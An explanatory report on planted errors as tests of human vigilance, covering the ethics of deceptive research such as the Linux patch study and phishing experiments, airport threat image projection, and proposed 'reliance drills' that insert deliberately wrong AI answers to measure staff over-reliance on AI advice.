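The clean-up accidentally produced better evidence. It found 39 patches that still needed repair and 25 that later patches had already repaired, so maintainers had originally accepted at least 64 faulty patches out of 435, or about 15 percent. These were honest mistakes, and a determined attacker might hide a flaw better, but the review involved no deception and led to repairs. In their paper, Wu and Lu also analysed 138 patches by other people that had introduced bugs, which required no deception either.

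A hospital could similarly have specialists recheck a random sample of the AI advice its doctors have accepted. This method works badly when errors are rare. If 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, specialists would have to check about 20,000 answers to find 20 errors, whereas the hospital could plant 20 in an afternoon.

### When researchers may deceive people

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) summarises the usual criteria for informed consent, which are that people receive a full description of the study, understand it, agree voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. Deception conflicts with the requirement for a full description. However, the US Common Rule, which covers federally funded research on people, lets an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not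 harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also tell participants afterwards what happened.

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, adapt such rules to computer security. They think deception can be justified if no less deceptive method would work, the study is valuable enough, and bystanders face little or no harm. The Linux study did badly on all three. IEEE S&P believed a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much safer. The study's value was low because its evidence was thin. The bystanders were all Linux users, who were safe only as long as nobody made a mistake in stopping the patches.

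IEEE S&P also criticised the lack of a debrief. A maintainer who is told only that a patch contains a bug doesn't learn that they were part of an experiment.

Many studies use less deception. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), participants agreed to a study whose description didn't mention phishing, played a fictitious person reading email, and learned the full purpose at the end. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) told people that the phishing messages were fictional and asked how convincing they were. This avoids deception, but it measures opinions about the messages rather than clicks.

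Standing consent is another option. The World Bank's post on development research, *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)*, argues that "mystery clients" who pose as ordinary customers don't deceive people who know beforehand that such visits may happen. This slightly overstates the case, since the people tested still believe that a particular client is genuine, but they have had a chance to object to the programme.

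The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* allow research on public code and emails but now require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. Under the guidelines, developers who accept patches from strangers have agreed only to contributions made in good faith. Researchers could still recruit maintainers willing to receive a few flawed patches at some point in the next year.

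### An email from a friend

An ethics board approved Indiana University's 2005 phishing experiment before it began. The researchers collected information about students' friendships from public pages on social networking sites. They then sent students an email that appeared to come from a friend, with a link to a page that asked for their university password. About 72 percent entered it, compared with 16 percent of students who got the message from a stranger at the university. The board had waived prior consent, and the researchers explained the experiment to the students afterwards.

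The case for deception was much stronger here than in Minnesota. The researchers wanted to know how much a friend's name reduces people's caution, and a role-play with invented friends couldn't have shown that. They also got a clear answer, because the study had a comparison group and hundreds of students.

Many students were still angry when they found out. The researchers had also used the names of the students' friends, who hadn't agreed to it either. Approval and a debrief make a deceptive study more defensible, but participants may still feel unfairly treated. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2008 warning that some phishing experiments on unsuspecting people, including work by one of the Indiana researchers, could legally count as fraud.

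### Do deceived people behave differently later?

Economists mostly ban deception in their experiments, while psychologists mostly allow it. Economists fear that people who have been deceived once won't believe the next researcher. In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested this fear at the University of California, Berkeley.

Researchers had 261 people, mostly students, play a game about trust. One player received $20 and could send any part of it to a partner, who received triple that amount and chose how much to send back. In half of the sessions, people believed they were playing with another person but were playing with a computer, and the researchers told them so at the end. Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to another experiment.

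| Share who came back | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% of 132 | 51% of 129 |
| Men | 48% of 56 | 65% of 48 |
| Women (calculated from the other two rows) | 66% of 76 | 43% of 81 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. But deceived women were much less likely to return than other women, while deceived men were, if anything, more likely to return than other men. Jamison and colleagues also found weaker evidence of differences in how people played the later games. They concluded that their results gave qualified support to the ban.

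Other research disagrees about whether deception affects behaviour. Jamison and colleagues describe a 1998 review that found hardly any effect, and a 2002 review by Ortmann and Hertwig that concluded deception does change people's expectations, suspicions and later behaviour. Hertwig and Ortmann returned to the question in 2008 in *Deception in Experiments*, which treats the harm from deception as a matter for evidence as well as moral argument.

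A newer study supports the psychologists. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) had more than 600 people play similar games without deception, and asked whether researchers had deceived them before. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* reports that people who said they had been deceived were no more suspicious than others, and that suspicious people played much like everyone else. However, the study could include only people who still volunteered for experiments, so it would have missed anyone deception had driven away, as may have happened with women at Berkeley.

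None of these experiments involved an employer, and employees can't skip the next round as easily as students can. Some older studies that Jamison and colleagues review found that past deception changed behaviour only when the next experiment resembled the first. If that holds at work, planted AI errors would mainly affect how staff treat AI advice, which is what the employer most needs to keep measuring.

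In the same literature, telling people beforehand that an experiment *might* include false information usually hasn't changed their behaviour, although the evidence is mixed. A hospital with an ongoing testing programme could therefore probably tell its doctors that some AI answers will be wrong on purpose without spoiling the test, provided such answers are rare.

### What an employer can borrow

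Research rules don't apply to most workplace tests. The Common Rule covers studies designed to produce generalizable knowledge, so a hospital that tests its doctors only to improve its own procedures usually doesn't need an ethics board's approval. It can still adopt the useful parts of ethics review. Someone outside the team that designed the test should be able to block it, the team should explain why a less deceptive test wouldn't work, and everyone tested should get a debrief, including those who noticed nothing.

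An employer can't simply copy the waiver of consent, because a waiver protects people only if an independent body grants it. It also can't rely much on individual consent, because employees aren't really free to refuse. European data protection authorities therefore consider consent a doubtful legal basis for collecting data about employees. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer would normally need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the employees' interests. It would also have to tell staff what it records and why, and record only what it needs.

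These rules matter because a test with seeded errors is also a form of monitoring, since it shows how carefully each person checks their work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages at work. This was partly because the courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras over supermarket tills where managers reasonably suspected serious theft. An employer testing whether its staff check AI advice has no such suspicion, so it would have much more trouble justifying secrecy.

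In many European countries, employees also elect a *works council* to represent them in dealings with management. In some countries the council has only a right to be informed and consulted. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration board, to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Software that records which doctor missed a planted error would very probably be covered.

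A works council can agree to a programme without knowing the dates, so the tests can still come as a surprise. It could insist that managers see results only for whole departments, that nobody faces discipline for missing a planted error, and that the employer deletes individual records within a month. The council's agreement isn't the same as each employee's consent, but a council can refuse a bad test more safely than a junior doctor can.

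An employer can give permission only for its own systems and staff. Xiao and colleagues note that the target's consent removes most of the legal risk of a deceptive test. But a hospital can't consent for its patients or for the company that supplies its AI system.

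## Fake weapons in airport X-ray images

Unlike the Linux maintainers, airport baggage screeners expect to be tested every day, because software regularly adds stored pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. This method is called *threat image projection*. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to bring it to American checkpoints, hoping to make screeners more diligent. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now runs those checkpoints, also uses the results to assess individual officers and plan their training, according to TSA's *Threat Image Projection*.

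Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how the system works at a European airport:

1. The software picks a bag at random and adds a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to its image. It does this to 2.9 percent of bags (1 to 4 percent is usual).
2. The screener examines the image and presses a button if it seems to contain a threat.
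3. The machine immediately shows whether the threat was a fake.
4. If it was, the fake disappears and the screener examines the bag again without it.
5. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

Screeners who miss a fake weapon also see a message about it after a set time, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). Every screener is therefore debriefed within seconds, whereas the San Diego hospital staff who didn't click on a fake phishing email heard nothing. Screeners know that the machine monitors them, but not which bag will be the next test. Each test delays the passenger by a few seconds at most.

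### Why the machine reveals the fake at once

Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon (an invented figure) and the machine adds a fake one to 2.9 percent of bags. Screeners would then see about 2,900 fake weapons for every real one. If they found out which were fake only at the end of the month, they would have good reason to assume that any weapon on the screen was a test.

Immediate disclosure removes this danger by giving every test a reliable exercise marker. The machine hides the marker while the screener is looking for a threat, then displays it before anyone opens a bag or calls the police. This is possible because there is time to display the marker between the screener noticing a weapon and acting on it.

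The second look at the bag also matters, because the fake may have covered a real threat or the screener may have stopped searching after finding it. People often have trouble finding a second or third target in the same image, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*.

When the machine displays a message that an alarm wasn't a test, screeners can no longer dismiss a bomb as a test, but they can still mistake it for something harmless. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may conclude from the message that the bag is harmless. In these screeners' experience, such bags nearly always have been, since many of the alarms come from oversized liquids or electronics that a passenger forgot to unpack. This is one reason why airports also run *covert tests*, in which someone tries to carry a real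 prohibited item through the checkpoint and no message appears.

### People miss what they rarely see

The fakes are meant to improve detection as well as measure it. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran in 2005, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did.

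People might miss more weapons when weapons are rare because they get worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer, or because they can still tell them apart but demand more evidence before reporting a weapon. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

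Professional screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US screeners on five sets of simulated bags. Half the bags in the fourth set contained a threat, compared with at most 5 percent in the others, and the screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set. They also did better in the last set than in the first three, so Hopkin suggests in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that airports could show screeners a simulated stockpile of weapons before a shift. The screeners were taking their final evaluation after training, so they were probably trying harder than they would on an ordinary workday.

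At an airport with projection, weapons still appear in only about 3 bags in 100, but even a small increase from almost none may help screeners a lot. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how likely players were to find it. On such a curve, raising the frequency from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000 helps about as much as raising it from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 100.

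### Do fake weapons help people find real ones?

Screeners might get better at finding projected weapons without getting better at finding real ones. Laboratory experiments can test for this by inserting extra targets and counting only how many of the other targets people find.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding extra targets helps people find rare ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched a screen for a T among Ls or an O among Qs, each of which appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary trials. They found 68 percent of these targets. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was, they found 76 percent of the ordinary targets. False alarms didn't increase noticeably. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*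 reports that false alarms had increased in earlier research with bursts of frequent targets, the only one of seven remedies that had worked.

The improvement depended heavily on what the extra targets looked like. When all of them were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at letters shaped like the most common targets, such as round letters when most of the extra targets were Os. Projecting mainly pistols might therefore do little to help airport screeners detect an unfamiliar bomb. At the European airport, bombs made up 60 to 65 percent of the roughly 1,000 images in each of its two libraries. That is sensible if bombs are the greatest danger, but attackers may still build one that looks unlike any in the libraries.

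Becker and colleagues are cautious about applying this to airports. Ts and Os have almost nothing in common, while a varied set of weapons might make people more alert to weapons in general. The extra targets also appeared in a quarter of all trials in the eye-tracking experiment, far more often than any airport shows fake weapons, so the benefit at a checkpoint could be smaller.

The machine's messages should make threats seem more common, because airport screeners are told about every fake weapon and about their own alarms but get no confirmation when they correctly clear an ordinary bag. By contrast, Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every trial, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

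There is less evidence from real airports. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted projection, compared with airports that hadn't. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt new technology may also train their staff better, which could explain some of the difference.

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which testers tried to get real prohibited items past them in cabin baggage. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had roughly 1.5 times the odds of catching one. That works out at about 85 percent for such a screener and 72 percent for one equally far below average. Finding fake weapons therefore takes much the same skill as finding real ones. But this doesn't show that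 the programme improves the skill, because people who are good at one task would be good at the other even if they learned nothing from projection.

An airport authority could find out by randomly assigning checkpoints to show fake weapons in either 1 percent or 4 percent of X-ray images, and then comparing the results of covert tests. It would need about 950 covert tests in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 79 to 84 percent. That is feasible for a large agency, since TSA was running roughly 6,500 such tests a year, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016).

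American screeners had worked with projected images for years when they failed to stop 95 percent of the dangerous items in an internal Homeland Security test in 2015. The result is weak evidence about projection, which covers only the search of X-ray images. GAO explains that the testers were probing the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures.

Having a second person check each image is another possible remedy, and it requires no deception. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets didn't improve detection over having two people check the images. An airport would need many more staff to have two people check every bag.

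### Images that look fake

A projected weapon tests a screener properly only if it looks like a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images from the airport's machines. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

The screeners found visible flaws, or *artefacts*, in 24 percent of the images. In 17 percent the weapon was in an impossible place, for example passing through the heel of a shoe, and in 15 percent it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The scenario was unrealistic in 26 percent of the images, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Overall, 34 percent of the images had artefacts, an unrealistic scenario or both.

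These figures don't show how often screeners recognise a fake at work. The raters had just had an hour of instruction in what artefacts look like, and could study each image as long as they wanted. When the researchers asked more generally whether an image looked artificial, the raters agreed for only 14 percent. But screeners may pick up on flaws without being aware of them. They also rarely see real bombs, so they may not know what a realistic one looks like.

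Most of the problems came from trays of loose belongings. When the software put the weapon among shoes, jackets and laptops, 65 percent of images had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8 percent when it put the weapon in a bag. Using bags more often would reduce these problems, but Riz à Porta and colleagues would still keep some fakes in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to the trays.

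Unrealistic images make screeners look better than they are, and could teach them to search for odd-looking pictures instead of weapons. At the airport where Buser and colleagues worked, screeners found a larger share of projected weapons than of the real ones used in covert tests, so a score of 90 percent on projected weapons doesn't mean a screener would catch 90 percent of real threats.

### How many images make a fair score

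A screener who happens to get several easy images in a row will look unusually good. Buser and colleagues measured this effect with 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years. They calculated the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. At a reliability of 0.7, for example, the other 30 percent of the variation is due to chance.

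| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed per screener (range over eight half-years) | Screeners who saw too few in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 on average (93 to 189) | 53% |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about one person | 214 on average (159 to 324) | 82% |
| 0.9 | Ideal for decisions about one person | 481 on average (357 to 728) | 100% |

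The requirement rose over the four years because nearly everyone's score rose. When most people find more than 90 percent of the fakes, the test no longer separates good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the stored images. They may have recognised them, although the average screener would have seen each stored weapon only a few times a year, in a different bag each time. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images whenever the average score approaches 90 percent.

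Reliability grows with the number of images according to the *Spearman–Brown formula*. If a score has reliability *r*, a score from *k* times as many images has reliability:

*k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

This makes monthly scores look doubtful. The average screener at the European airport saw 345 fake weapons in half a year, or about 58 a month. If 125 images give a reliability of 0.7, then by the formula 58 images give only 0.52, so luck would account for almost half of the differences between screeners' monthly scores.

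Suppose an airport retrains every screener who finds fewer than 80 percent of the fakes in a month (the target is invented). A screener who sees 58 fakes a month and finds 85 percent of them in the long run has about a 15 percent chance of falling below the target in any one month, and about an 86 percent chance of doing so at least once a year. Most such screeners would have to retrain each year because of chance, even though their long-run rate is above the target. An employer that planted only 20 errors in AI advice would know even less about any one employee.

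### Scores, discipline and morale

Employers act on these scores. European rules require screeners who miss the minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results. TSA sets a secret monthly target, and officers who miss it must take remedial training. If American screeners see about as many fakes as European ones, TSA's policy has the problem described above.

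In one June, 501 of the 830 screeners at Orlando's airport failed the test, according to a leaked memo reported by Fox News (2015). That is 60 percent, a rate too high to be bad luck. A TSA spokesman said the officers did better in July. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have become much more skilled within a month, so the June images may have been unusually hard.

The scores are also flawed because they count only the fakes that a screener finds. Someone who flags every second bag will score very well but hold up the queue. To correct for this, an airport would need to know each screener's false alarm rate, but the system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only a total number of rejected bags. Airports could instead show complete images of prepared bags, some with a weapon and some without. This would also prevent most artefacts, but it works only where the screener can't see that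 the bag on the belt is different.

There is little direct evidence of how screeners feel about the fakes. Screeners in the research by Catchpole and others said the system made their work more engaging, which is plausible for a job that otherwise consists of looking at thousands of harmless bags. The complaints in Labor Notes' *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizers* (2013) are about TSA's formal pass-or-fail exams, which it says lower morale and put jobs at risk. It suggests that the agency could instead monitor officers during their ordinary duties, which projected images already allow.

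Harsher consequences may explain why the exams cause more resentment. GAO reports that officers could lose their position if they failed part of the annual exam two or three times, whereas a low projection score led to retraining. Officers had also told TSA that parts of the exam made them needlessly anxious. In 2015 the agency split the exam into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs for the practical tests, and more people passed. With projected images, each test lasts seconds and another soon follows, so a single mistake matters much less.

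The arrangement also depends on routine administration. TSA switched projection off for an extended period on some new American X-ray machines because the software wasn't compatible. Nearly 14 percent of airports reported no projection results in fiscal year 2013, and TSA had no procedure for checking that every airport had sent its results. It used the results it received to replace images that were too easy and to review those that screeners often missed, but it didn't look for national trends.

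Such trends could be more useful than individual scores, because luck has much less effect on an average over hundreds of screeners. Buser (2023) gives an example in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The EU lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, probably because of laboratory research on other kinds of task. In a four-month trial at a European airport, a group of screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time in a separate room. Their detection rate fell as a session went on only when they had to examine many images per minute, and Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

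## Deliberately wrong AI answers as a test of staff

Airport screeners see fake weapons every day, but the doctors, teachers and programmers who check AI output rarely get a comparable test. Hunter and colleagues proposed one, the reliance drill, in 2024. Two years later, nobody seems to have published a trial of reliance drills or an account of an employer using them. The case for them therefore rests on studies of how people handle AI errors and on experience with similar tests.

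### One altered draft in a thousand

Hunter and colleagues call people *over-reliant* when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better on their own. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose from an AI system but would have chosen the same dose alone is not over-reliant by this definition, but doesn't know the drug well enough. A drill that tests for over-reliance therefore needs errors that the person would normally avoid when working alone.

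Their main example is an AI assistant that drafts a doctor's replies to patients' emails. The doctor can edit each draft or send it unchanged. A hospital would run the drill in five steps:

1. Decide how to impair the AI. Doctors are usually accurate when they write their own emails, so the hospital chooses a small mistake that could affect a patient's health.
2. Assess the risk. Most of these emails aren't urgent, and the hospital can stop doctors from sending any during the drill. A doctor who has to answer a patient at once can suspend it.
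3. Run the drill. The assistant puts a medical error into perhaps one draft in a thousand. A doctor who tries to send that draft may be over-reliant.
4. Look for harm. The investigators check that no false advice got out and that doctors haven't become too sceptical of the assistant.
5. Correct over-reliance. The hospital tells the doctor about the mistake immediately, and considers a training course if many doctors make such mistakes.

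If the hospital blocked every email, doctors would soon notice, so it would be better to block only the altered draft. Even then, a doctor might phone the patient with the false advice or repeat it to a colleague. The hospital should also send a correction to doctors who delete the draft without comment, because they may remember what it said.

Scoring the drill is difficult because a doctor may rewrite a draft's greeting and leave the wrong dose in place. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors in real pilots used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them, so the software has to check whether the error is still there. One experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected AI text that contained invented source material.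 A hospital could use the same categories.

A drill could also plant omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A drill that used only wrong doses wouldn't show whether doctors notice when a draft fails to tell a patient to stop taking a drug.

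Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills for some work, such as nuclear command and military monitoring in which operators use AI to look for hostile activity. These operators would face planted errors only in a training environment, in sessions long enough that they have to stay alert for as long as they would on duty.

### The trial that Hunter and colleagues designed

Hunter and colleagues also describe an experiment to test whether the drills work. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and another would get AI advice. A third would get the same advice plus a drill, in which the advice on one or two unscored questions is deliberately wrong. Students in the third group would learn immediately whether they had accepted the wrong advice, then continue the test. A possible fourth group would get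 the wrong advice without the feedback.

Including a group that works alone is a good idea, because it shows which questions students can answer without help. But Hunter and colleagues suggest measuring over-reliance by counting the questions on which this group does better than a group with AI advice. With 50 students in each group, that count would be very noisy. On a question that 60 percent of students get right with or without the AI, the group working alone would still do better about 46 percent of the time by chance. The researchers could instead compare how often each group follows the AI's advice on questions where it is wrong.

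The trial also would not show whether the effect lasts. Students in an exam are already paying attention, while a hospital wants to know whether its doctors read drafts more carefully six months later. Hunter and colleagues compare their drills to simulated phishing, where immediate feedback barely changed how often people clicked, so there is reason to expect little from feedback on one or two planted errors. However, a doctor who nearly sent a patient the wrong dose may take the lesson more seriously than someone who clicked on a fake parcel notice.

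### How well people catch AI errors

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on this. More than 1,300 teachers from Greece reviewed student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Both groups saw the same work and the same wrong grade, so any difference in how they responded must come from the label.

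Teachers were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they believed it came from an AI system, but corrected lenient grades about equally often either way, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Leaving more harsh grades uncorrected widened by 22 percent what Goulas and colleagues call the grading fairness gap, a measure of how far off the revised marks still were. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people see strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

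The label made little difference to lenient grades, so this doesn't show that people miss every kind of AI error more often than human errors. The 22 percent is also a relative figure, so we can't tell from it how many marks a student would lose. If doctors also trust an AI system more when it seems strict, they may miss its errors more often when it gives an unnecessary warning than when it omits a needed one. A hospital drill that planted only one of these kinds of error would then give a misleading score.

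*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes two medical studies that found similar problems. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In the other, 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression, and made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible symptom, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

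Human review can still be very effective. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A modern AI system's errors may be harder to catch, because a wrong diagnosis can read well, whereas a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

People can also trust AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight. Overconfidence in their own judgement was a major reason. A reliance drill would miss this undertrust, because a doctor who ignores every AI suggestion will always pass. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that such a doctor may harm patients by rejecting a correct diagnosis.

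### Whether meeting errors makes people more careful

The main argument that drills could teach staff as well as test them is that ordinary experience with a good AI system is misleading. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Routine use usually goes well, so people trust the system more and more, and serious failures may be too rare to correct that trust. This is a hypothesis that they did not measure. If it is right, planted errors could give staff experience of failures without the harm that real ones cause.

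The evidence is mixed. EDPS cites a process-control study to support the claim that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review in which training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even in experts. Both can be true, because training may reduce the bias without preventing it, and telling people that a machine can fail is different from letting it fail while they are using it.

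An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, describes an experiment in which people used a poor algorithm for several rounds, with an explanation of how it worked, and still didn't learn to disregard its recommendations. Encountering bad advice may not be enough to teach people to reject it. In a drill, people would at least learn immediately which piece of advice was wrong.

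There is even less evidence on whether planted errors would make people distrust a good system. Comparing total scores in Hunter and colleagues' trial could test this. If the students who had the drill answered fewer questions correctly than those who had only AI advice, the drill would probably have made them reject good advice as well.

### What nine drills a year can show

Suppose a doctor receives 40 drafts a day, works 220 days a year, and gets an altered draft once in a thousand. The number of drills in a year is:

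*40 × 220 ÷ 1,000 = 8.8*

A doctor who misses three of nine errors in a year has a miss rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 7 to 70 percent. A doctor who normally misses 7 percent of errors would miss three or more out of nine in about one year in 40, and one who normally misses 70 percent would miss three or fewer about as rarely. A year of drills therefore can't distinguish a careful doctor from one who hardly reads the drafts.

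The hospital would need around 85 drills, or roughly one altered draft in every hundred, to estimate one doctor's miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. The original rate is high enough if the hospital only wants an average for 100 doctors. Together they would face 880 drills a year, so the hospital could estimate the average to within about 3 points.

As with airport screeners, a score that counts only missed errors favours people who object to everything. Gan and Gan recommend also counting false alarms and combining the two rates in an index of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

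*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes 1.645. In an invented example, one doctor catches 80 percent of the altered drafts and wrongly objects to 5 percent of the good ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.5. Another doctor catches 95 percent but wrongly objects to 40 percent of the good ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.9. The second doctor would do better in a reliance drill but is worse at telling good drafts from bad.

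In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones gives *d′* a standard error of about 0.25. One doctor would need more than 11 years of reliance drills to encounter 100 planted errors. The hospital could instead show the doctor 200 prepared drafts in an announced session, but that would measure how well the doctor can spot errors, not how carefully the doctor reads during ordinary work.

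Even one missed error may be useful if it leads only to a minor response such as a break, which does no harm if it proves unnecessary. An unnecessary disciplinary hearing would do a great deal of harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a miss could lead to a break, a change of task or more training, but they warn that managers may reuse the data to judge performance.

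### When most of the errors are staged

A drill's effect on the reporting of real errors depends on how often the AI makes mistakes on its own. The table compares a fairly unreliable assistant with a very good one. In both cases, the drill alters one draft in a thousand.

| | Real error once in 500 drafts | Real error once in 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors one doctor meets in a year | 17.6 | 0.9 |
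| Staged errors one doctor meets in a year | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Share of errors that are staged | 33% | 91% |
| Errors of both kinds for each real one | 1.5 | 11 |

A doctor who knows about the programme and finds a wrong dose from the better assistant has good reason to think it's a test. If each report takes two minutes, doctors would spend 22 minutes reporting for every real error they caught and reported, compared with 3 minutes with the worse assistant. Many would presumably correct the draft without reporting the error, which protects their own patient but not the patients of other doctors who get the same mistake.

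Staged errors could make up a larger share of the errors doctors notice than of all errors. If doctors catch 90 percent of the staged errors but only 45 percent of the real ones, half of the errors they notice will be staged, even with the worse assistant.

Drills could also make an assistant seem less reliable to doctors than it is. The better assistant would seem 11 times as unreliable as it is, and doctors who judged it by experience would waste time double-checking it. The hospital could publish the real error rate, if known, alongside the drill results.

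Telling doctors immediately when an error was staged would help here too, just as immediate disclosure keeps airport screeners from dismissing real weapons as tests. A doctor would report any error with one button. If the error was staged, the software would say so and close the report at once. Otherwise, it would pass the report to someone who can investigate. The hospital should count corrected and reported errors separately, because a doctor who corrects a draft without reporting the error isn't over-relying on the AI but still leaves colleagues unwarned.

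Staged errors also have a benefit for reporting, since they allow the hospital to estimate how many real errors go unreported:

*real errors ≈ real errors reported ÷ share of staged errors reported*

If 100 doctors report two-thirds of the staged errors and 1,200 real ones in a year, the assistant probably made about 1,800 real errors. The other 600 either reached patients or were corrected by doctors who didn't report them. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as staged ones. If they are harder to spot, the true number is higher.

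*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a method that relies on real defects, so nobody has to be deceived. For a sample of AI-generated work, a company would record what kind of human review it had and whether any defects were found during the review, before the work went into use or afterwards. However, the records would leave out defects that nobody ever finds, which planted errors are good at revealing.

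### What European rules ask of overseers

The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance but doesn't require anyone to test for it with planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* how the Act divides responsibility. Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty to raise awareness falls on the provider, although the over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

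Awareness is a modest goal, because a company might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual, and people who know about automation bias can still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, though overseers may have others, such as an aversion to algorithms. An assistant that drafts routine emails might not count as high-risk, since the European Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk.

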